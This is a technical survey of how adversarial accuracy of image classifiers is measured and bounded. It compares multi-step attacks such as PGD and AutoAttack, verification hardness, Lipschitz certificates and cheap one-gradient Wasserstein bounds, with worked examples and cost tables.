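# Cheap analytic bounds on adversarial accuracy as substitutes for multi-step attacks

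## What adversarial accuracy is and what a bound on it can say

A classifier assigns every input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class and choosing the class with the highest score. In the early 2010s, two research groups independently found that someone who knows the network can often change its choice by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks built for provable robustness. These altered inputs are usually called adversarial examples. Ordinary accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right, does not measure this vulnerability. Adversarial accuracy, also called robust accuracy, is the share that it still gets right when an adversary may alter each input within stated limits.

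Those limits consist of a norm and a number. Let $x$ be the input and $\delta$ the perturbation the adversary adds to it. For images, researchers most often measure $\delta$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm allowed, and the norm ball is the set of all perturbations within that budget. The $\ell_\infty$ ball is a box, so the adversary can change every pixel by the full budget at once. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and are stored in 256 levels, a budget of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by up to eight levels. Figures for different norms or budgets are not comparable. The budget also depends on the pixel scale. If a program divides the pixels by 0.25 before the network receives them,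 a budget of 8/255 on the original scale becomes 32/255 on the new one.

For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, adversarial accuracy is

$$A(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i:\ x_i+\delta \text{ receives class } y_i \text{ for every } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0$, $A(\varepsilon)$ is the clean accuracy. The accuracy ratio, $A(\varepsilon)/A(0)$, is the fraction of originally correct inputs that no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify. Inputs that the network gets wrong don't count towards $A(\varepsilon)$, even if its prediction is stable under every allowed perturbation. Because $A(\varepsilon)$ is measured on a finite test set, it has sampling error as an estimate for images in general. With 1,000 images and a value near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, even if the result for each image is exact.

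A last definition ties the others together. The margin of an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score,

$$M(x)=F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x),$$

where $F_j$ is the score of class $j$. It is positive when the network is right, and the adversary's aim is to bring it to zero or below. Adversarial accuracy is therefore the share of inputs whose margin stays positive at the worst point of the ball. Finding that worst point is the hard part, and methods differ mainly in how they get round it.

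### Attacks bound the figure from above, proofs from below

An attack is a search for a perturbation that works. The cheapest common one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It uses the loss $\mathcal{L}(x,y)$, the quantity that training drives down, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the gradient of the loss, meaning the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value. FGSM then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

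$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\big).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no allowed perturbation could raise it further. Real loss surfaces curve, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the update is

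$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the ball around the original image. In $\ell_\infty$ the projection simply clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its starting value. FGSM is the case of a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the image itself.

A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, and anyone can check this by running the network on the altered input. If an attack fails, a better search might still succeed. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is fair evidence that PGD seldom misses a much higher loss, though they conceded that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. The share of images that survive an attack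 is therefore an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, which stronger attacks can tighten. This is also true of AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks usually used as the reference.

A proof of robustness errs in the opposite direction. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a budget and tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the class. When it succeeds on a correctly classified image, that image certainly counts towards $A(\varepsilon)$. When it fails, the image may still be robust and the method of proof too crude. The share of images that are correct and proved robust, the certified accuracy, is a lower bound:

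$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;A(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack side by side, as is common. Suppose a network classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack breaks 300 of those, and a verifier proves 400 robust. The remaining 150 are undecided, so adversarial accuracy lies between 40% and 55%, and the accuracy ratio between 0.47 and 0.65. Narrowing these ranges requires a stronger attack or a verifier that can prove more images robust.

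Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are each ambiguous on their own. High accuracy under attack can mean a robust network or a weak attack, and low certified accuracy can mean a fragile network or a loose verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) adds that certified accuracy can also fall merely because the developers trained the network against one kind of bound and evaluated it with another. Running both an attack and a verifier also exposes programming errors, since an attack that succeeds on an image "proved" robust shows that the proof software is faulty. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to attack even networks that come with proofs.

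### Why nobody simply computes the exact figure

In the most common type of network, the difficulty comes from the rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the whole network is linear and the search for an adversarial example becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns to consider.

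*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that a fast exact verifier for ReLU networks is unlikely to exist. It showed how to turn any 3-SAT formula, a standard type of logical formula, into a ReLU network whose output reaches a target value only if some input satisfies the formula. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT, which computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. The paper concluded that the verification problem is NP-complete, but its proof had gaps. For instance, it assumed that an adversary's input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the gaps, confirmed the result, and showed that the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

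The complexity class depends on how the question is worded. Asking whether an allowed input reaches a forbidden output is NP-complete, and a single adversarial example proves a yes answer. Asking whether an input is safe is the complementary problem, which is in coNP. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves the safety question coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, whatever full-dimensional polyhedron the inputs come from. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is such a polyhedron and a two-class margin is a single output, so the result applies to small robustness questions of the kind that adversarial accuracy poses.

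Verification is hard in the worst case, but not every instance is hard. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Their solver could still need several hours to find the smallest damaging perturbation for a single input of a network that size, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). Solvers have since improved a great deal, but users must still choose between two kinds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes them as complete verifiers, which search through cases and may take exponential time, and incomplete verifiers, which solve an easier, relaxed problem in polynomial time and sometimes fail to decide.

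### A linear classifier needs no attack

In one case the exact answer takes a line of algebra. Let a two-class classifier compute the single score $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ a constant, and choose class $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. Giving class $-1$ a fixed score of zero makes the margin equal to $y(w\cdot x+b)$. A perturbation changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the adversary does most damage by moving every pixel the full distance $\varepsilon$ against the correct class, and the total damage is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. An input is therefore safe exactly when

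$$y(w\cdot x+b)>\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

Take $\|w\|_1=1$ and five test inputs with the margins below. The budgets are 4/255 ≈ 0.0157 and 8/255 ≈ 0.0314.

| Margin | No perturbation | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | correct | safe | safe |
| 0.05 | correct | safe | safe |
| 0.03 | correct | safe | not safe |
| 0.01 | correct | not safe | not safe |
| −0.02 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
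| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The accuracy ratio is exactly 0.75 at the smaller budget and exactly 0.50 at the larger. FGSM would produce the same values, because the sign of the gradient gives the worst perturbation for a linear score.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to explain why tiny changes to an image can reduce accuracy so much. If an image has $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, the worst perturbation moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by only $\varepsilon$. Their linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed with a budget of 0.25.

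### The same argument for any network

What made the linear case easy was a known limit on how fast the score can change. The Lipschitz constant supplies such a limit for a general network: it is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Suppose that a network's vector of scores $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ when both input and scores are measured in the same $\ell_p$ norm. Then no perturbation can change a correct prediction if

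$$\|\delta\|_p<\frac{M(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

The factor $2^{1/q}$ is 2 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $\sqrt2$ for $\ell_2$. To prove the claim, let $y$ be the correct class, $j$ any other class, and $a$ and $b$ the amounts by which the perturbation changes their scores. The lead of $y$ over $j$ shrinks by at most $|a|+|b|$, which is at most $2^{1/q}\|(a,b)\|_p$ by Hölder's inequality. Since $a$ and $b$ are two entries of the change in the score vector, $\|(a,b)\|_p$ is at most the norm of the whole change, which is at most $L\|\delta\|_p$. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $2^{1/q}L\|\delta\|_p$. Under the stated condition this is less than the margin, so the lead over every other class stays positive.

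*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal guarantees for individual inputs, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) stated the $\ell_2$ version with its factor of $\sqrt2$. The proof above is close to the one for general norms in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Once $L$ is known, a certificate takes one forward pass per image, far less computation than any multi-step attack.

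Zhang and colleagues also point out that knowing $L$ alone is not enough to improve the radius, because it is exact for some functions with that constant. It may still be far too small for a particular network. In the example of five inputs above, if the scores are $w\cdot x+b$ and zero, $L$ is 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the certificate is half the margin. Certified accuracy is then 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, against true values of 60% and 40%. If the same classifier is written with scores $\tfrac12(w\cdot x+b)$ and $-\tfrac12(w\cdot x+b)$, the margins and decisions are unchanged, but $L$ falls to one half and the certificate becomes exact.

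For deep networks, the larger loss of certified radius usually comes from $L$ itself, which can seldom be computed exactly and is replaced by an upper bound, such as the product of the layers' constants. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that the radius from a computed bound on $L$ is at most the radius from the true constant, which is at most the radius from the local constant around the image, which is at most the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. For a network trained without constraining $L$, they estimated that the gap between the computed bound and the true constant shrank the radius about fortyfold, which can leave a valid certificate too small to be useful.

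### Four strengths of statement

Anyone who replaces an attack with a calculation has to decide how strong a claim the result must support. The available methods support claims of four strengths: guarantees, statements that hold with a stated probability, asymptotic results, and estimates. Published work often calls all four "bounds".

A guaranteed bound holds for a given network and perturbation budget, and no attack within that budget can contradict it. The Lipschitz certificate gives a guaranteed lower bound on adversarial accuracy when its $L$ is a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The accuracy under any attack that respects the budget is a guaranteed upper bound. These guarantees cover only perturbations in the ball, so they do not apply to an adversary who rotates the image instead.

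Randomized smoothing is the main source of guarantees that hold only with a stated probability. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote of the original network's answers. Zhang and colleagues mention that this typically requires 100,000 noisy copies of a single image. An unlucky sample of noise can produce a false certificate, but the user limits the chance of that in advance. If each certificate fails with probability at most 0.001, one should expect no more than one false certificate in a thousand. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. A bound can also depend on chance less visibly. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute the magnification of each layer by an iterative method with a random start. With one start, their error bound holds with a probability of only a little over 20%, but this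 rises rapidly towards certainty with many starts. Quoting the final radius as a plain guarantee leaves out the probability that the bound fails.

An asymptotic bound becomes correct as the budget shrinks to zero, but the size of its error at any fixed budget is unknown. One-gradient bounds, which use a single loss gradient per image, are asymptotic. For example, suppose that moving one pixel by $t$ changes the margin to $0.03-0.5t-50t^2$. The gradient at the starting point is $-0.5$, so a straight-line calculation puts the safe distance at 0.06, but the margin reaches zero at $t=0.02$. The calculation therefore gives the right verdict at a budget of 4/255 but wrongly declares the input safe at 8/255. Distinguishing the two cases requires some information about the curvature, because the value and gradient at the starting point are the same in both.

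The weakest kind of figure has no theorem connecting it to the true adversarial accuracy, even if its derivation uses one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proves that a radius computed from the Lipschitz constant near an image is safe, but then estimates that constant statistically from sampled gradients. The sample can miss the steepest point in the ball, making the constant too small and the radius too large. For this reason, Tsuzuku and colleagues say that approximate local constants cannot certify anything. Such an estimate may still be close to the truth for most images and useful for comparing networks, but it cannot serve as a lower bound on adversarial accuracy.

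## What attacks cost and how closely they measure adversarial accuracy

A cheap bound competes with attacks on two counts: how much computation it takes, and how far its answer lies from the true adversarial accuracy. The usual unit of computation is the pass through the network, forward or backward, and each step of PGD needs one of each kind. An attack that takes $T$ steps, starts afresh from $R$ random points and aims in turn at $K$ wrong classes therefore needs up to

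$$2\,T\,R\,K$$

passes per image. PGD-50, which is PGD with 50 steps, takes 100. On 10,000 images, the size of the test set of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), that makes 500,000 forward and 500,000 backward passes, a million in all. Five random starts raise the total to 5 million, and aiming each of them at all nine wrong classes raises it to 45 million. One loss gradient per image takes 20,000.

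Attacks use extra starts and targets because a single run can move in the wrong direction. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a three-class linear classifier and a single-number input. Raising the input brings one wrong class closer to being predicted but never changes the prediction, while lowering it can make the other wrong class the prediction. PGD keeps moving in whichever direction it starts, so two random starts succeed with probability 75%. Two runs that each target a different wrong class always succeed. Across a million random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that could be attacked successfully, and on only 92.39% of those with a single reachable wrong class. For linear classifiers, trying every wrong class provably finds the worst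 perturbation. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, though Gowal and colleagues expect the method to work well where a network is nearly linear within the ball.

### AutoAttack

RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The attacks have fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them for a new network.

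| Part | Method | Passes for an image that survives |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 100 steps of PGD with an adaptive step size | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | 100 such steps against each of 9 wrong classes | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 100 steps towards the nearest boundary with each of 9 wrong classes | 1,800 to 2,700 |
| Square Attack | random search with 5,000 trials, using scores only | 5,000 |

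APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point found so far. The second loss function guards against a numerical failure of the first. When a network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, which is one form of gradient masking. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another difference between scores,

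$$\mathrm{DLR}(x)=-\frac{M(x)}{F_{(1)}(x)-F_{(3)}(x)},$$

where $F_{(1)}$ and $F_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time.

On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to 0%. On another, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, but Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. Croce and Hein ran an ensemble of these four attacks on 49 networks from published defences. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

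The number of passes AutoAttack takes depends heavily on the network under test. Once one of its parts succeeds on an image, the rest are skipped, so the robust images account for most of the passes. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) counted the passes on 30 networks. Under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the average per image ran from 183, for a network with no robust images, to 6,691, for one on which 67.8% of images survived. These averages are about 2 and 67 times the number of passes PGD-50 takes. If each surviving image takes 9,700 passes, the upper total from the table, the survivors alone contribute about 6,580 to the average of 6,691. The upper total assumes that FAB takes two backward passes per step, an inefficiency in its code that Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack software.

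The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. In the same benchmark on CIFAR-10, one version of PGD took 282 seconds to make about 2,000 passes per image, while the original APGD code took 712 seconds to make about 1,500.

### Cheaper attacks

The first serious attempt to match AutoAttack at a fraction of the price was the minimum-margin attack, which Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. It works directly on the difference between the score of the correct class and that of one wrong class, without any rescaling. The fast version tries only the three wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, takes 20 steps against each, and stops as soon as one attempt succeeds. These are the results for a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

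| Attack | Seconds | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 60 | 51.14% |
| Minimum-margin, 3 classes, 20 steps | 126 | 46.69% |
| Minimum-margin, 9 classes, 100 steps | 1,421 | 46.11% |
| AutoAttack, untargeted | 3,885 | 46.43% |
| AutoAttack, targeted | 5,970 | 46.12% |

The fast version took about 3% of the time of untargeted AutoAttack and came within 0.3 points of its result. Compared with the targeted version, which Croce and Hein recommend, it took closer to 2% of the time and the gap was closer to 0.6 points. The results differed more on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where adversarial accuracy was 49.15% under the fast attack and 47.36% under targeted AutoAttack. PGD-20, which took the least time of the attacks in the table, overstated adversarial accuracy by at least five points.

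A more recent method leaves PGD's updates unchanged but skips steps that cannot affect the result. Doldo and colleagues noticed that when an image is robust, PGD with a fixed step size often ends up cycling among the same few points on the surface of the ball. Each step depends only on the current point, so once PGD returns to an earlier perturbation, it repeats the same sequence forever. Since nothing in that sequence fooled the network, the attack has failed. Their program stores a hash of every perturbation and stops at the first repeat. The argument requires a fixed step size, no momentum, and a network that always returns the same gradient for the same input.

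The outcome is identical to that of full PGD. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the two gave the same accuracy to the second decimal on all 12 networks tested, and the saving in steps was often large:

| Images | Networks | Reduction in steps | Speed-up by step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% to 92% | 1.7 to 12 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% to 96% | 1.8 to 28 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | under 2% on two, about 96% on two | none, or 23 to 26 times |

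ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Running time fell almost as much as the step count on most networks, though on one CIFAR-10 network a 46% cut in steps saved only 35% of the time. The method saves less when the step limit is lower, with savings of 20% to 60% in several cases at 100 steps. It saved nothing on two CIFAR-100 networks because PGD rarely fell into a cycle within 1,000 steps.

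The baseline for these reductions is a version of PGD that already stops when it fools the network. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, lacks this check. The check is useful because most successful attacks are short, with a median of two or three steps on every network, although a few images took hundreds.

Many researchers run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a study of the trade-off between telling classes apart and resisting attack, dropped FAB, reduced the steps from 100 to 40 and used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. Part of any such difference is chance, because estimating accuracy on all 10,000 images from a random 2,500 gives a standard error of about 0.9 points when accuracy is near 50%.

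### How close the measurements come

Doldo and colleagues found that plain PGD came within 1% of the adversarial accuracy measured by the RobustBench attack ensemble on four of their five ImageNet networks. The differences were up to 3% on CIFAR-10 and up to 7% on CIFAR-100. These runs allowed PGD up to 1,000 steps, so the results may not hold for PGD-20 or PGD-50. Even when the two attacks agree, both may have missed a perturbation that would fool the network.

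Careless use of an attack can cost more accuracy than the choice of attack. Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under a common cap of 2,000 passes per image. They scored each attack over all perturbation budgets at once. Let $A_a(\varepsilon)$ be the accuracy under attack $a$, and $A_*(\varepsilon)$ the accuracy when one keeps the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which $A_*$ reaches zero, the score, which they call optimality, is

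$$\frac{A(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}A_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{A(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}A_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best known result at every budget, which no attack did. Under $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored 97.6% and single-step FGSM scored about 63%.

The same attack could score very differently from one library to another. Under $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in ART. The ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one, and these used up the cap before the attack could explore smaller budgets. On ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and another library's version 97%, because the original uses cross-entropy loss by default and the other version uses DLR. The benchmark also revealed programming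 errors, including attacks that crashed partway through. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that anyone who relies on library code should audit it first, because a network that looks robust under a poor implementation may be easy to fool.

The way an attack is run can affect the accuracy it measures, apparently even in a paper devoted to attacks. Doldo and colleagues argue that PGD is often stronger than APGD, and report that a well-known CIFAR-10 network had 69.35% accuracy under APGD and 62.02% under PGD. But Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% with APGD on what appears to be the same network, with the same budget and loss. The 69.35% figure probably reflects how APGD was run, so it is weak evidence against APGD.

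Scionis and colleagues applied the idea of scoring over all budgets to the networks themselves. They use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the class of each image. The share of images whose smallest known perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on adversarial accuracy at that budget, so one run gives a bound at every budget, whereas AutoAttack has to be rerun for each. When they reran AutoAttack over a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking under $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and all ten moved by at least two under $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet. A leaderboard position at 8/255 or 4/255 is therefore a poor guide to which network is more robust at another budget.

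They also combined minimum-norm attacks into ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, which provide an independent check on AutoAttack. On 13 networks not used to choose the combinations, the largest ensemble was slightly weaker than AutoAttack at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets, leaving accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. Under $\ell_2$ it was stronger by 1.5 points on average. One ImageNet network kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack had overstated that network's adversarial accuracy by at least 4.8 points on the images tested. Every attack in the new ensembles follows gradients, so the ensembles can fail on networks with gradient masking, for which AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

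The fixed limits provide a shortcut for checking whether a new network improves on an old one. If the new network's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below the old one's after 12,000, more computation can only lower the new curve further, so Scionis and colleagues would reject the new network at that point. This shows only that the new network does worse than the old one's measured curve, which a stronger attack might also lower.

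### The saving depends on the attack

The figures below give the compute needed per image, measured in loss gradient computations. The figures for early stopping are averages over correctly classified images.

| Method | Passes | Multiple of one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One loss gradient | 2 | 1 |
| PGD-50, every step | 100 | 50 |
| PGD-1000, every step | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| PGD-1000 with early stopping, CIFAR-10 | 52 to 752 | 26 to 376 |
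| PGD-1000 with early stopping, ImageNet | 119 to 845 | 60 to 422 |
| AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | 183 to 6,691 | 92 to 3,346 |

An attack can thus take 26 times or more than 3,000 times as much computation as the same one-gradient calculation, depending on how the attack is run. A claimed speed-up means little without the name of the attack, the number of steps, starts and target classes, and whether the attack stops when it succeeds. The speed-up also depends on the network's robustness, because fragile networks take little computation to attack. Measured running times, given later for the one-gradient bounds, also depend on the code and the hardware.

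On ImageNet, the hardest attack for a bound to improve on is PGD that stops early. On four of the five networks it needed only 60 to 69 steps per correctly classified image, and its estimate of adversarial accuracy was usually within 1% of the ensemble's. A bound that takes one gradient would reduce computation there by a factor of about 60, but an error of several percentage points would be a lot to accept for that saving. The case for a bound is stronger where PGD seldom cycles, or where adversarial accuracy is needed for every checkpoint of a long training run and even 60 steps per image is too many.

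## Computing an upper and a lower bound from one gradient per image

PGD-50 computes fifty gradients for every image, each at a different point. The gradient at the original image gives the rate at which the loss can rise, and *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He et al., 2023) uses it to bound the accuracy ratio from above and below. The upper bound is the accuracy under a one-step attack, so it remains valid even if a stronger attack lowers accuracy further. The lower bound is asymptotic at best. The conference version changed the preprint's "certified bounds" to "asymptotically certified bounds", but both versions still refer to "theoretical guaranteed bounds" later in the text.

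### The calculation

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the network on each of the $N$ test images. Record the clean accuracy $A(0)$, the mean loss $V(0)$ over all images, and the mean loss $W$ over the misclassified ones.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each image's loss with respect to its pixels. Add up the absolute values of its entries to get $\|g_i\|_1$, and average this over the images to get the gradient term $G$.
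3. Move each image by one FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$, clip the pixels to their valid range, and run the network again. Record the new accuracy $A_1$ and the new mean loss $V_1$.
4. Compute the upper bound $R^u$ and the lower bound $R^l$ on the accuracy ratio:

$$R^u=\frac{A_1}{A(0)},\qquad R^l=\min\left\{\frac{W-V(0)-\varepsilon G}{W-V(0)},\ \frac{W-V_1}{W-V(0)}\right\}.$$

Multiplying either bound by $A(0)$ gives a bound on adversarial accuracy. The full procedure takes three passes per image, two forward and one backward, compared with 100 for PGD-50. The first of the two lower-bound formulas doesn't need the third step, so computing it alone takes only two passes.

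Suppose a network classifies 90% of its test images correctly, with a mean loss of 0.2 on those and 2.0 on the rest. Then $V(0)=0.9\times0.2+0.1\times2.0=0.38$ and $W-V(0)=1.62$. If the gradient term is 12 and the budget is 4/255, the predicted rise in mean loss is $12\times4/255\approx0.188$, and the first formula gives

$$1-\frac{0.188}{1.62}\approx0.88,$$

or an adversarial accuracy of about 79.5%. Suppose also that the moved images have a mean loss of 0.58 and that the network still gets 81% of them right. The second formula then gives 0.877, which is the smaller of the two, and the upper bound is 0.90. The calculation therefore places adversarial accuracy between 78.9% and 81%. Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowers the first formula to 0.77, and it reaches zero at about 34/255.

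Two coding errors can silently make the result wrong. The first is to differentiate the mean loss of a batch, as training code usually does, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. With batches of 100, $G$ in the example would be 0.12 and the first formula would give 0.999. The second is to compute the gradient on a different pixel scale from the budget. The two scales must match for the same reason they must in an attack.

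### The Wasserstein threat model

Bai and colleagues derive these formulas for a wider class of adversaries than the one considered so far. They treat the test set as a probability distribution that gives each labelled image a weight of $1/N$, and they let the adversary replace it with any other distribution that is close enough. Closeness here means Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must carry the weight to turn the first distribution into the second, using the most economical plan. Carrying weight from one label to another costs infinitely much, so the adversary can change pixels but not correct answers. If the most economical plan moves each image $i$ by a perturbation $\delta_i$, the distance of order $p$ is

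$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\delta_i\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The order $p$ determines how the adversary can divide the budget among images. A separate norm measures the change to each image.

For $p=2$ the budget limits the root-mean-square size of the perturbations. An adversary who leaves half the images unchanged can perturb the others by $\sqrt2$ times the budget, so a budget of 8/255 allows changes of about 11/255 on the images where they do most harm. As $p$ grows, the largest perturbation dominates the sum, and at $p=\infty$ the distance is the largest perturbation.

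The infinite-order case therefore gives exactly the adversarial accuracy $A(\varepsilon)$ defined earlier. If a distribution lies within infinite-order distance $\varepsilon$ of the test set, some plan moves no weight further than $\varepsilon$, so all the weight that starts at image $x_i$ stays in the norm ball around $x_i$, with its label unchanged. The network classifies all of that weight correctly unless the ball contains a misclassified point, in which case the adversary can move all of it there. The lowest accuracy the adversary can reach is thus the share of images whose balls contain no misclassified point. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) also identifies $p=\infty$ with the standard evaluation.

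This way of describing an adversary came from research on training. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to apply it to neural networks. According to Bai and colleagues, earlier papers used it to motivate training methods but tested the trained networks with ordinary per-image attacks. Their own paper includes an attack for finite $p$. Leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench averaged 57.66% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 45.46% when the same budget applied only to the root mean square.

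That lower figure depended on the choice of loss. With the DLR loss, which AutoAttack uses, the root-mean-square attack left accuracy at 79.00%. The true value cannot exceed the 57.66% that AutoAttack measured, because the wider threat model allows every perturbation that the per-image one does, so the attack was plainly wasting its perturbation budget. Bai and colleagues set the DLR loss to zero on misclassified images so that the attack would use no more of the budget on them. This version lowered accuracy to 45.46%. The rest of this section concerns $p=\infty$ unless it mentions another order.

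### How fast the worst-case loss rises

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the highest mean loss that an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can cause. Computing it exactly is as hopeless as computing adversarial accuracy, but its slope at zero has a closed form:

$$V(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon G+o(\varepsilon),\qquad G=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|g_i\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The term $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that becomes negligible relative to the budget $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The dual norm $\|g\|_*$ is the largest value of $g\cdot\delta$ over perturbations $\delta$ of norm 1. If perturbations are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$, and if they are measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the Euclidean length of $g$. When $p=\infty$, the exponent $q$ is 1 and $G$ is the plain average used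 in the procedure.

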